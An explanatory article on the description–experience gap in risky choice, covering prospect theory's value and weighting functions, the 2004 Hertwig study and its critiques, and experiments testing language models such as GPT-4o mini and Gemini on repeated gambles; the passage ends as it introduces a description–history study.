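# The description–experience gap in risky choice and its test in language models

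## The finding: rare outcomes count for more when read about than when sampled

The description–experience gap is a difference in how people choose between risky options, depending on how they learned the odds. In a decision from description, people read the possible outcomes and their probabilities before choosing, such as a 10% chance of losing 32 against a sure loss of 3. In a decision from experience, they aren't told the odds and have to learn them from the outcomes they see. Even when the options are identical, people who read the odds tend to choose as if a rare outcome were more likely than it is (overweighting), while people who learned from experience tend to choose as if it were less likely (underweighting). Psychologists documented the gap in the early 2000s using small money gambles, and researchers have since looked for it in language models.

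"Rare" in this research usually means a probability of 20% or less. This cutoff comes from *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, an influential 2004 study by Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, who acknowledge that it is somewhat arbitrary. The study opens with the example of a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. Parents who look it up read that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has a seizure. A doctor knows the same figures, but has also vaccinated many children and almost never seen either reaction. If people weigh rare events differently when they read about them than when they learn from experience, the parents and doctor can disagree about the vaccine even though they agree on the figures.

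### Expected value and prospect theory

The oldest yardstick for a gamble is its expected value. Multiply each outcome $x_i$ by its probability $p_i$ and add up:

$$EV = \sum_i p_i x_i$$

A 10% chance of losing 32, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of −3.2. That is slightly worse than a sure loss of 3, so someone who maximises expected value takes the sure loss.

Expected utility theory, which goes back to Daniel Bernoulli, replaces each sum of money with its usefulness to the person and leaves the probabilities alone. People violate that theory in regular ways, and Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, proposed an alternative that changes both halves of the multiplication. Outcomes count as gains or losses from a reference point, and a decision weight takes the place of each probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, supplied the formulas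 that most later work uses. The first is the value function:

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\beta} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

The median estimates were 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for λ. An exponent below 1 flattens the curve as amounts grow, so losing 32 is about 8 times as bad as losing 3, although the amount is 10.7 times as large. The λ makes a loss count 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size.

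The second formula is the probability weighting function, which turns a probability into the weight it gets in a choice. Gains and losses have separate versions:

$$w^{+}(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}} \qquad w^{-}(p) = \frac{p^{\delta}}{\left(p^{\delta} + (1-p)^{\delta}\right)^{1/\delta}}$$

The median estimates were γ = 0.61 and δ = 0.69. With those values, the weight is above the true probability when *p* is small and below it when *p* is moderate or large. Every gamble in the 2004 study has only one nonzero outcome, so the gamble's value is the weight times the value of that outcome.

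These numbers come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions. A computer displayed a gamble with its probabilities written out, and the students chose between it and a series of sure amounts until the program found the amount they considered equally good. For a 5% chance of winning 100 dollars, the median was a sure gain of 14 dollars, nearly three times the expected value. For a 5% chance of losing 100 dollars, it was a sure loss of 8 dollars. At 95%, the medians were a sure gain of 78 dollars and a sure loss of 84 dollars. So the students tended to seek risk for unlikely gains and likely losses, and to avoid it for likely gains and unlikely losses. Tversky and Kahneman call this the fourfold pattern, and 22 of the 25 students showed all four parts. Overweighting small probabilities also helps explain why people buy both lottery tickets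 and insurance.

Every student in that experiment made decisions from description, so the curve estimates only how people treat odds they have read. Tversky and Kahneman also endorse their formula only for probabilities between about 0.05 and 0.95. They warn that people may greatly overweight probabilities closer to zero or ignore them altogether.

### One gamble, worked through

Take the choice between a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. The weight for the 10% is

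$$w^{-}(0.10) = \frac{0.10^{0.69}}{\left(0.10^{0.69} + 0.90^{0.69}\right)^{1/0.69}} = \frac{0.204}{(0.204 + 0.930)^{1.449}} = \frac{0.204}{1.200} \approx 0.170$$

The values of the two losses are

$$v(-32) = -2.25 \times 32^{0.88} \approx -47.5 \qquad v(-3) = -2.25 \times 3^{0.88} \approx -5.92$$

The gamble is therefore worth 0.170 × (−47.5) ≈ −8.08. The sure loss, at −5.92, is less bad, so the theory predicts that people take it.

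How low would the weight have to fall before the prediction flipped? The two options are equally bad when the weight times 32 to the power 0.88 equals 3 to the power 0.88. The λ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

$$w = \left(\frac{3}{32}\right)^{0.88} \approx 0.125$$

The gamble is the better option at any weight below 0.125, so choosing it does not prove that the weight is below 0.10. Someone who gave the rare loss a weight of 0.11 would be overweighting it but would still gamble, because the flattening of the value curve reduces the impact of the loss of 32. Someone who weighted the 10% exactly right would gamble too (0.10 × −47.5 is −4.75, better than −5.92). What the choice reveals about the weight depends on the assumed value function. If value were proportional to money, the break-even weight would be 3/32, or about 0.094, and choosing the gamble would prove that the weight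 is below 0.10.

### Learning the odds by clicking

The challenge to the weighting curve began when Barron and Erev (2003), in *Small feedback-based decisions and their limited correspondence to description-based decisions*, had people choose repeatedly between two unmarked buttons on a screen. Each click paid out a random draw from that button's hidden distribution. In one problem, one button always paid 3, and the other paid 4 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. When Kahneman and Tversky described that choice in words, 20% of people took the risky option. In the button version, an average of 63% took it across the trials.

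Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, list four more of the problems. Over 400 trials, people chose a 10% chance of winning 32 over a sure 3 only 28% of the time, and chose a 10% chance of losing 32 over a sure loss of 3 60% of the time. A person who dislikes risk in gains and likes it in losses would do the same, so those two results alone are weak evidence of underweighting. The other two are harder to explain that way, because people took more risk for gains than for losses. They chose a 90% chance of winning 10 over a sure 9 in 56% of trials, but chose a 90% chance of losing 10 over a sure loss of 9 in only 37%. All four results fit the explanation that people underweighted the rare outcome, whether it was the 32 or the 10% chance of getting zero.

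Researchers call this set-up the feedback paradigm. People make many choices, each of which counts toward their earnings, and see the outcome of each one immediately. Hertwig and Erev (2009), in *The description–experience gap in risky choice*, distinguish a partial version, in which people see only what their chosen button paid, from a full version that also shows what the other button would have paid. Barron and Erev used the partial version, in which people have to weigh what they could learn by trying the less familiar button against the money they may lose by doing so.

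It also differs from a decision from description in two ways. People learn from outcomes instead of reading the odds, and they choose hundreds of times instead of once. Either difference might cause the underweighting of rare outcomes. Weber, Shafir and Blais used a design that separates the two, now known as the sampling paradigm. People click on either button as often as they like without winning or losing money, and when they feel ready, they make one choice for real money. Underweighting should persist in this design if learning from outcomes causes it, and disappear if repeated choice does.

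### The 2004 study

Hertwig and colleagues ran that test with 100 students at the Technion in Haifa, using six problems from Barron and Erev. Fifty read the options on a screen. The other fifty saw two buttons and could press them as often as they liked to sample outcomes before choosing. Each student worked through three of the six problems, so each percentage below is based on 25 people. Everyone received 4.50 dollars for turning up and 2 cents for each point won.

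In the table, H is the option with the higher expected value and L is the option with the lower. "4 at 80%" means an 80% chance of gaining 4 and a 20% chance of gaining nothing.

| Problem | Option H | Option L | Rare outcome | Description: H / L | Experience: H / L | Change in H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 at 80% | 3 for sure | 0 at 20% | 36% / 64% | 88% / 12% | +52 |
| 2 | 4 at 20% | 3 at 25% | 4 at 20% | 64% / 36% | 44% / 56% | −20 |
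| 3 | −3 for sure | −32 at 10% | −32 at 10% | 64% / 36% | 28% / 72% | −36 |
| 4 | −3 for sure | −4 at 80% | 0 at 20% | 28% / 72% | 56% / 44% | +28 |
| 5 | 32 at 10% | 3 for sure | 32 at 10% | 48% / 52% | 20% / 80% | −28 |
| 6 | 32 at 2.5% | 3 at 25% | 32 at 2.5% | 64% / 36% | 12% / 88% | −52 |

In Problem 3, worked through above, 36% of those who read the odds chose the gamble over the sure loss, compared with 72% of those who sampled.

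All six differences are in the direction that underweighting predicts. People who sampled chose the option with the rare outcome less often than people who read descriptions when that outcome was good (Problems 2, 4, 5 and 6), and more often when it was bad (Problems 1 and 3). The differences averaged 36 percentage points, and all but the one in Problem 2 were statistically significant. Their exact sizes are not very reliable, because each cell had 25 people and a single person moves a percentage by 4 points. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig later pooled many sampling studies and found smaller gaps on average. But the experience group's choices had a correlation of 0.93 with those in Barron and Erev's earlier feedback experiment, which is good evidence that the effect does not require repeated choices.

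With its 1992 parameters, prospect theory predicts the more popular option in five of the six described problems. It narrowly misses on Problem 5, where it favours the 10% chance of 32, which 48% of readers chose. Hertwig (2011) points out in *The psychology and rationality of decisions from experience* that the fourfold pattern reversed among people who sampled. They took risks for likely gains and unlikely losses, and mostly avoided risk for unlikely gains and likely losses.

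Problems 1 and 2 also allow a test that doesn't assume a particular value function, as *The Role of Information Sampling in Risky Choice*, a later chapter by the same four authors, explains. Problem 2 cuts both chances of winning in Problem 1 to a quarter, from 80% to 20% and from certainty to 25%. If people weight probabilities in proportion, this reduces the value of both options by the same factor, so anyone who prefers the 4 in one problem should prefer it in the other, whatever money is worth to them. From Problem 1 to Problem 2, the share choosing the 4 rose from 36% to 64% among readers, much as Kahneman and Tversky had found with the same pair (20% and 65%), and fell from 88% to 44% among samplers. Since the value function cannot account for either shift, this comparison avoids the problem with the worked gamble, though it still compares group percentages and reveals little about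 any one person.

People drew a median of only 15 samples per problem, split about evenly between the two buttons. In Problem 1, one student clicked the sure button seven times and saw 3 every time, then clicked the risky button eight times and saw 4 seven times and 0 once. The student chose the risky button.

Hertwig and colleagues offered two explanations for the underweighting: people rely on small samples, in which a rare outcome often appears less frequently than its probability implies, and they give recent draws more weight than earlier ones (recency).

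### What "underweighting" means

Hertwig and colleagues use "underweighting" in the same "as if" sense as prospect theory, to mean that people chose as if the rare outcome were less likely than it is. The word describes the pattern of button picks, although it can be misread as describing a mental process. They did not ask the students to estimate any probabilities, and they did not fit a weighting function to the choices in the table.

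Hertwig and Wulff (2021) stress in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* that underweighting is measured against the true probability built into the button, not against what a person happened to see. Suppose someone draws seven times from the button in Problem 5, gets zero each time, and takes the sure 3. That counts as underweighting the 32, even though the person never learned that a 32 existed and made good use of the seven draws.

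People can even overestimate the chance of a rare outcome while choosing as if they underweighted it. Barron and Yechiam had 24 students choose 100 times between a sure loss of 3 and a 15% chance of losing 20, and showed them the results of both options after every choice. From round 51 on, the students also estimated the chance that the big loss would come up next. Their average estimate was 27%, although they had seen the loss about 16% of the time, yet they chose the risky option in 80% of those rounds. Fifteen of the 24 students both overestimated the chance of the loss and chose as if they underweighted it. Because the two options have equal expected value, a taste for risk in losses could explain part of the preference for the gamble. It is less likely to explain all of it, because a second experiment included a version with gains only, and people still chose the riskier option about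 80% of the time across its two versions.

The pattern also doesn't identify a mental process. Blavatskyy (2003), in *Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"*, showed that a rule with no probability weights can reproduce much of Barron and Erev's data. The rule is to pick whichever option is more likely to pay better than the other, and someone following it would appear to underweight rare events. A sure 3 beats a 10% chance of 32 nine times in ten, so the rule picks the 3, as people did in 72% of trials. Between a 25% chance of 3 and a 20% chance of 4, each option beats the other with probability 0.2, so the rule predicts no preference, and people split 49% to 51%.

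Regenwetter and Robinson raise a more general objection in *The construct-behavior gap in behavioral decision research* (2017). They argue that overweighting and underweighting are hypothetical constructs, and that linking them to observed choices between pairs of gambles requires an explicit theory of how they produce those choices. As Hertwig and Pleskac summarise the argument in *The Construct–Behavior Gap and the Description–Experience Gap*, part of the difficulty is that people differ from one another and from one occasion to the next, which simple ways of inferring preferences from choices can miss. Problem 4 illustrates this. The experience group as a whole moved in the direction underweighting predicts, with 56% taking the sure loss, but the other 44% took the gamble, as did most of the people who had read the odds.

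## Why the choices differ, and whether prospect theory survives

### Small samples

People who sample often choose without ever having seen the rare outcome. If a button pays 32 with probability 0.1, the chance of seeing no 32 in *n* draws is $0.9^n$, which is 59% for 5 draws, 48% for 7 and 35% for 10. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, work through Problem 6 of the 2004 study, a choice between a 2.5% chance of 32 and a 25% chance of 3. If 100 people draw eight times from each button, about 82 see only zeros from the first. Of those, about 73 see at least one 3 from the second, so they appear to be choosing between nothing and a chance of 3.

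The average observed frequency is still correct. With five draws from the 10% button, 59% of people never see the 32, and the other 41% see it in 24% of their draws on average. Together that makes 10%. But the distribution is lopsided, with a skewness of

$$\frac{1 - 2p}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}$$

which is about 1.2 for 5 draws and 0.27 for 100. This doesn't mean that a majority see too few rare outcomes at every sample size. With seven draws, a single 32 already puts the observed frequency at 14%, and 52% of people see at least one.

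The group's average is correct, but its choices are still skewed toward the sure 3 because each person chooses once, from their own sample. Of every hundred people, the 59 who saw no 32 take the sure 3, and the other 41 can't make up for it by choosing the gamble twice.

Real samples are about this small. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled 80 data sets with 45,239 decisions from experience. When people could stop sampling whenever they liked, they drew a median of 20 times across both buttons, or 14 if one option was a sure amount. In 36% of those trials, they missed at least one possible outcome.

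### The defence of prospect theory

Fox and Hadar argue that sampling error explains almost the whole gap, and that calls for a second theory of risky choice are premature. Their argument runs as follows:

1. When nobody states the odds, prospect theory applies its weighting curve to the probabilities a person believes in. The true probability is irrelevant if only the experimenter knows it.
2. The frequencies people see differ from the true probabilities, and rare outcomes are often missing.
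3. People judge the frequencies they have seen accurately.
4. With the 1992 parameters applied to those frequencies, prospect theory predicts choices from experience about as well as it predicts choices from description.

To test the third premise, they had 46 students sample, choose and estimate the probabilities. The median correlation between estimated and observed probabilities was 0.97, with a typical error of 6 percentage points. For the fourth, they reanalysed the raw data from 2004. Prospect theory correctly predicted 27% of the experience group's choices from the true probabilities and 69% from the observed frequencies, compared with 63% of the description group's choices. The improvement was largest in Problem 5 (a 10% chance of 32, or 3 for certain), from 20% to 84%, and Problem 6, from 12% to 76%. In Problem 4 it was only from 44% to 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

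Aydogan and Gao (2020) point out in *Experience and rationality under risk* that a gap can appear even when everyone has the same weighting curve. Suppose half of a group never sees a 10% outcome in five draws and the other half sees it once, so the observed frequencies are 0% and 20%. The 1992 curve for gains gives a 20% chance a weight of 0.261, so the group's average weight is 0.130. People who read "10%" give it 0.186 on the same curve, so the samplers as a group seem to care less about the rare outcome.

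The 69% is weaker evidence for the fourth premise than it seems. Someone who has seen seven zeros from one button and seven 3s from the other will choose the second button. Prospect theory predicts this, but so does any theory in which people prefer more money to less, and the weighting curve doesn't affect the prediction. Wulff and colleagues found that people chose the button with the higher average in their sample 89% of the time when the sample lacked a possible outcome, and 66% of the time when it was complete. People could do this by comparing the two averages, without using probabilities. The reanalysis is therefore good evidence that sampling error matters, but it does little to show that people weight the frequencies they see according to the 1992 curve.

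### Experiments that control the sample

If sampling error were the only cause, the gap should vanish once readers and samplers have the same odds. Rakow, Demes and Newell (2008) gave each reader the frequencies that some sampler had seen, a method known as yoking. Hau and colleagues (2008) multiplied the payments by ten in one experiment, which raised the typical sample from 11 draws to 33, and in another made people take a large fixed number of draws. Ungemach, Chater and Stewart (2009) also fixed a large number of draws, but arranged them so that the observed frequencies equalled the true probabilities. Wulff and colleagues list the gaps:

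| Experiment | Sampling error | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Rakow and colleagues | eliminated by yoking | 4.8 |
| Hau and colleagues, higher payments | reduced | 13.0 |
| Hau and colleagues, fixed large samples | reduced | 14.8 |
| Ungemach and colleagues, first experiment | eliminated | 18.7 |
| Ungemach and colleagues, second experiment | eliminated | 22.7 |

Rakow's result is the best evidence in defence of prospect theory, but yoking can shrink the gap without showing how anyone treats a rare outcome. If the sampler never saw the 32, the yoked reader has to choose between a sure zero and a sure 3, and both people take the 3. A later yoked experiment by Hau and colleagues found a gap of 10 percentage points.

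The gap averaged 14.8 points across all the controlled experiments. Oddly, that is more than the 9.7 points that Wulff and colleagues report for ordinary sampling studies. (They also report 13.4 points on a second measure, the drop in the share of choices that prospect theory predicts with its 1992 parameters.) The type of problem probably explains the difference. In ordinary sampling studies, the gap averaged 20.2 points when one option was a sure amount, as it was in most of the controlled experiments, and only 7.5 when both were risky. Two risky options may each contain a rare outcome, and the effects can cancel. When one option was sure, the gap also grew as the rare outcome became rarer. It shrank as people worked through more problems, and paying people for their choices made no detectable difference.

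Wulff and colleagues also examined 3,681 choices in which people saw roughly the true odds, within a tenth of the true probability. The gap persisted in these choices, in five of the six problems with enough data to examine separately. But in one experiment by Camilleri and Newell (2011), the gap was 26.1 points overall and only 3.5 among people whose samples matched the true odds. On balance, sampling error is the largest known cause of the gap, but it is too strong to say that it explains the gap "almost entirely".

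Hadar and Fox (2009), in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, offer a second defence of prospect theory. Even a perfectly representative sample leaves people unsure which outcomes are possible and which are certain. Someone who has seen a button pay 3 a hundred times still doesn't know that it always pays 3. When people saw samples that matched the true probabilities and then learned what each event would pay, they took risks for unlikely gains and avoided them for likely gains, as people do when they read descriptions of the gambles.

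Aydogan and Gao removed this uncertainty too. Their samplers drew all 20 balls from a virtual urn without putting any back, so they could know the exact odds and every possible outcome. They still chose as if they gave rare outcomes less weight than readers did (*p* = 0.031). However, the difference was significant at only one of the seven probabilities, 95%, where the rare event was missing the larger prize.

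### Recency, memory and the search for patterns

Hertwig and colleagues' other explanation from 2004, recency, has held up less well. Of 21 earlier data sets, 10 showed recency, 9 showed no effect of order and 2 showed the opposite. Wulff and colleagues traced the disagreement to who decided when sampling stopped. When participants decided, the later part of the sample predicted their choice better than the earlier part, by 4 to 8 percentage points, but there was no difference when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. If fading memory caused recency, the effect should have been stronger in the fixed samples, which were usually longer. A better guess is that people stop soon after they see an outcome that convinces them. Either way, recency can hardly explain the gap that remains in experiments with fixed samples.

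Another possibility is that people see plenty of outcomes but base their choice on the few that come to mind. Suppose someone has seen 100 outcomes, ten of them a 32, and recalls five at random. The chance that none of the five is a 32 is about 58%, nearly the same as for someone who drew only five times. This would explain why underweighting persists over hundreds of trials in the feedback paradigm. In support of this explanation, Kopsacheilis (2017), in *The role of information search and its influence on risk preferences*, found that the gap was smaller when a record of past draws stayed on the screen. Forgetting can't fully explain the gap, though, since Fox and Hadar's students could report the frequencies accurately. People may know how often an outcome occurred and still choose based on a few examples.

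The past outcomes people recall may depend on what has just happened. In *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning*, Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015) propose that people look for patterns, even in random sequences, and consult earlier occasions that followed a similar run of outcomes. Right after a rare loss, few earlier occasions match, and most of those were not followed by another loss, so the risky button looks safe. After a long run without losses, many earlier occasions match, and some of those were followed by a loss. The model therefore predicts that the influence of a rare outcome dips soon after it occurs, rises above its usual level many trials later, and then fades. Plonsky and colleagues found this "wavy" pattern in published data from repeated choices. Simple recency would instead make the influence strongest immediately after the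 rare outcome.

### Ambiguity and the format of the odds

A stated 20% is exact, while one success in five draws is compatible with many underlying probabilities. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, put a number on the difference. Take a choice between a sure 2 and a button that paid 12 once and nothing four times. The sure 2 has the higher expected value if the true chance of the 12 is below one sixth. Someone who started out considering every probability equally likely should now believe, by Bayes' theorem, that

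$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}(2, 5), \qquad P\left(\theta < \tfrac{1}{6}\right) \approx 0.26$$

where θ is the true chance of the 12. So there is a 26% chance that the sure 2 is the better option. For someone who reads that the chance is exactly 20%, there is none.

To separate this uncertainty from the act of sampling, they added a group that read a summary of a sample, such as "four zeros and one 12". People who read stated probabilities gave rare outcomes the most weight, people who read a summary gave them less, and people who drew the outcomes themselves gave them the least. Part of the gap therefore requires no first-hand experience, since it appears when people read about a sample instead of a probability.

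The format in which people represent odds might also affect their choices. Nie, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience*, showed people samples that matched the true odds exactly. Participants estimated those odds more accurately as frequencies ("2 out of 10") than as percentages. This suggests that people may remember sampled odds as frequencies, but it doesn't establish that the format changes what they choose.

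Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description–Experience gap*, tested format, memory, ambiguity and sampling error in one design. They assigned 198 people to five groups. Everyone valued gambles based on decks of coloured cards, and the groups differed in how they learned what the decks contained. The last two columns give the median weights that Cubitt and colleagues inferred for a 5% and a 10% chance of winning.

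| How people learned the odds | Weight of 5% | Weight of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Read percentages | 0.121 | 0.186 |
| Drew all 40 cards, knew it was the whole deck, saw a record | 0.100 | 0.145 |
| Same, but without knowing it was the whole deck | 0.070 | 0.090 |
| Knew it was the whole deck, but saw no record | 0.061 | 0.065 |
| Drew only 18 cards, saw a record | 0.070 | 0.105 |

In the raw choices, the average gap between readers and samplers was 9.35 percentage points, close to the figure from the meta-analysis. Only the underrepresentation of the rare outcome in some samples had a statistically significant effect by itself. Changing the format alone made little difference to the fitted curve. But with about 40 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, and each added feature of experience moved choices in the expected direction. Changing the format and removing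 the record together significantly lowered the weight of a 2.5% chance, from 0.096 to 0.019. Cubitt and colleagues compared the groups at nine probabilities, though, so this one result is only suggestive.

### A gap in choices is not a gap in weights

Someone who never saw the 32 adds to the choice gap, but their choice doesn't show how people weight a 32 they have seen. Researchers can fit a weighting function using the frequencies people saw, and this function and the choice gap can support opposite conclusions.

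Several studies have fitted the same two-parameter curve to both kinds of decision:

$$w(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

A γ below 1 gives the weighting curve its familiar shape, steep near 0 and 1 and flat in the middle, and a γ above 1 reverses it. A lower δ lowers the whole curve. Abdellaoui, L'Haridon and Paraschiv (2011) let people sample and then told them all the possible outcomes. Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues (2016) ran three experiments on what they call a reversed description–experience gap. The table compares these two studies' estimates, as Wulff and colleagues report them, with those from the complete-sampling study. The last column shows the weight each curve implies for a 5% chance.

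| Study | γ, description → experience | δ, description → experience | Implied weight of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdellaoui and colleagues (gains) | 0.65 → 0.66 | 0.70 → 0.59 | 0.094 → 0.078 |
| Glöckner and colleagues, Experiment 1 | 0.73 → 0.55 | 0.32 → 0.39 | 0.036 → 0.072 |
| Glöckner and colleagues, Experiment 2 | 0.96 → 0.55 | 0.70 → 0.48 | 0.040 → 0.087 |
| Glöckner and colleagues, Experiment 3 | 0.65 → 0.42 | 0.80 → 0.79 | 0.106 → 0.187 |
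| Aydogan and Gao | 0.43 → 0.61 | 0.41 → 0.33 | 0.103 → 0.052 |

Abdellaoui and colleagues found that the probability weighting curve had the same curvature whether people read the odds or sampled, but was lower after sampling, which looks like caution about uncertain odds. In Glöckner's experiments, people who sampled gave a 5% chance about twice as much weight as people who read the odds. In the complete-sampling study, people who sampled gave it half as much weight as those who read the odds, almost exactly 5%, but the margins of error on both parameters are consistent with no difference between the groups.

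Some of this disagreement comes from differences in the choice problems used. Wulff and colleagues found that choices from experience fit a roughly straight line when one option is a sure amount, and the familiar curve when both are risky. Glöckner's data supplied many of the problems with two risky options. The fitting method matters too. Glöckner and colleagues fitted data collected by Erev and colleagues in 2010 and found overweighting after sampling, while Markant and colleagues (2015) fitted the same data with a different model and found underweighting. No study in the table found a curve that reverses after sampling.

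### Equal odds and mixed choices

The gap can also appear when no outcome is rare. In *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, Ludvig and Spetch (2011) had people choose repeatedly between a sure gain of 20 points and a 50% chance of gaining 40, and between a sure loss of 20 and a 50% chance of losing 40. When people read descriptions of the options, they gambled more for losses than for gains. When the same people learned the options by opening coloured doors, they gambled more for gains. Neither sampling error nor any account that relies on rare events can explain this, since the risky doors gave the better outcome close to half the time.

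Ludvig and Spetch suggest that people have a separate value function for experienced outcomes. Memory could also explain the choices. Klingebiel and Zhu cite research by Madan and colleagues in which extreme outcomes were overrepresented in memory. If that happened here, the win of 40 would make the risky gain more attractive and the loss of 40 would make the risky loss less attractive, which matches the observed pattern.

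Most of these experiments presented both options in the same way. In *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices*, Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur (2025) also had people choose between a described option and a sampled one, as when a patient compares a familiar drug with one from a leaflet. The fitted value and weighting functions clearly differed between people who only read descriptions and people who only sampled. When one option was described and the other sampled, the fitted functions were the same for both options, and people did not systematically favour either. So how people weight an option's outcomes also depends on how they learned about the other option.

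### What the evidence refutes

A single weighting function applied to the true probabilities, regardless of what people have seen, cannot explain their choices. Fox and Hadar propose applying the same function to the observed frequencies instead. This works much better but still fails, because gaps remain when the samples are accurate, and the fitted functions differ between people who read the probabilities and people who sample the outcomes. The simple opposite view, that experience inverts the weighting curve, does no better, because Cubitt and colleagues and the studies in the table above mostly find the usual shape once they account for what people saw.

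Prospect theory survives as a framework but loses predictive power. Kahneman and Tversky proposed it for gambles with stated probabilities, and its structure doesn't require the same weighting function in every situation. Abdellaoui and colleagues already let the function vary with the source of the uncertainty. If the weighting function, and perhaps the value function, depends on how people learned the odds and what other options they have, the theory can describe almost any set of choices but can't predict them until someone has measured both functions in that situation. It also doesn't explain how long people sample or which outcomes they remember, and much of the gap arises at those stages, before any weighting begins.

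## Tests of general language models

Researchers have tested general-purpose language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, on gambles like these. One experiment used the feedback paradigm and another compared stated odds with printed lists of past outcomes, but neither used the sampling paradigm.

### A hundred rounds with feedback

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, ran the feedback experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people. Each person and each model run made 100 choices between two options with unknown payoffs, and was shown both options' payoffs from that round after each choice. The researchers ran each model 40 times per task in each of two formats. In the chat format, earlier rounds stayed in the conversation. In the record format, every new prompt also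 listed all past choices and payoffs.

The table gives the share of rounds in which they chose the first option named, for three of the four tasks.

| Options | Copying the last winner | Gemini, record | Gemini, chat | GPT, record | GPT, chat | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at 90% and −10 at 10%, or a sure 0 | 90% | 74% | 85% | 90% | 82% | 71% |
| −1 at 90% and 10 at 10%, or a sure 0 | 10% | 16% | 14% | 33% | 49% | 28% |
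| 9 at 50%, or 6 whenever the 9 fails to come up | 50% | 61% | 50% | 53% | 51% | 65% |

The first gamble loses 0.1 per round on average and the second gains 0.1, so people and models both leaned toward the worse option in each problem. They chose as if they underweighted the rare outcome, and in most cases the models did so more strongly than the people. A general taste for risk can't explain this pattern, because both groups took the gamble more often when the rare outcome was bad than when it was good.

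Horowitz and Plonsky explain the models' choices by something close to copying the last winner, which means choosing whichever option paid more in the previous round. In the first task, the rule works out as follows:

1. The gamble pays 1 in nine rounds out of ten, which beats the sure 0. After 90% of rounds, then, the gamble is the last winner.
2. Anyone following the rule takes the gamble in the round after each of those wins.
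3. After a loss of 10, the sure 0 is the last winner, so they switch to it.
4. In the next round the gamble usually pays 1 again, and they go straight back.

The rule gives 90% gambling whatever the size of the loss, so a 10% chance of losing 10,000 would give the same result. In the second task, the gamble wins only one round in ten, so the rule gives 10% gambling.

People's choices look more like they are based on a slightly larger sample. Suppose someone recalls three past rounds at random and picks the option with the better average. In the first task, they gamble unless at least one of the three is a loss of 10, so they gamble $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of the time. In the second, they gamble only if at least one of the three is a win of 10, which happens 27% of the time. The observed rates were 71% and 28%. This rule is fitted to only two averages, and other rules could produce them too.

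Horowitz and Plonsky also counted how often each group's choices agreed with the copying rule. Across all four tasks, the rule matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices and 67% of people's. A high match can be misleading in the first task, because someone who always took the gamble would match the rule in about 90% of rounds. The task with the 9 and the 6 is a better test, since always choosing the same option would match the rule only half the time. In that task, the rule matched 87% to 100% of the models' choices and 58% of people's.

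GPT-4o mini in the chat format is an exception. It took the second gamble in 49% of rounds, and copying the last winner matched only 56% of those choices. Repeating a choice after a positive payoff and otherwise switching matched 92%. The sure option pays 0, which isn't positive, so a player following this rule leaves it at once, usually loses 1 on the gamble and then returns. In the long run, the player gambles 1/1.9 of the time, or about 53%. The model's 49% is therefore weak evidence that it underweighted the rare win.

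One of two human patterns missing from the models' choices was the wavy recency effect, in which people were least sensitive to a rare outcome exactly three rounds after it occurred. The models reacted most strongly in the next round, and their reaction had almost vanished by the round after that.

The other pattern, which no model showed, is "surprise triggers change". People become more likely to switch after a rare outcome, even when it favoured the option they had already chosen. In the first task, people who had just chosen the sure 0 moved to the gamble 58% of the time after seeing it lose 10, and 48% of the time after seeing it pay 1.

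The models relied on the last round even when every prompt contained the full record, so forgetting can't explain this reliance. Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that training a model to predict the next word teaches it to rely on recent text, but they didn't test this.

Neither the people nor the models in the experiment saw stated odds, so it tests underweighting from experience, not the description–experience gap. With the 1992 parameters, prospect theory values the first gamble at −2.19 and the second at −0.33, so it predicts that people who read the odds would refuse both. It predicts refusal of the second because a loss of 1 counts for more than twice as much as a gain of 1. People in the experiment were also reluctant to take the second gamble, but without a group that read the odds, we can't know whether learning from feedback changed that choice.

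### Stated odds against a printed history

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, did include stated odds. They gave 20 models and 360 people three pairs of gambles, each in a version with gains and a version with losses:

- 100 at 33%, or 96 at 34%
- 5,000 at 80%, or 3,500 for sure
- 7 at 10%, or 4 at 20%

The prompt either stated the probabilities or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. The paper calls the difference between the two sets of choices the description–history gap. Every model answered 324 questions ten times each. The questions covered both orders of the options, eight different histories per gamble and three instructions about whether to explain the choice. Only the second and third pairs contain a rare outcome, which in the second pair is the 20% chance of getting nothing.

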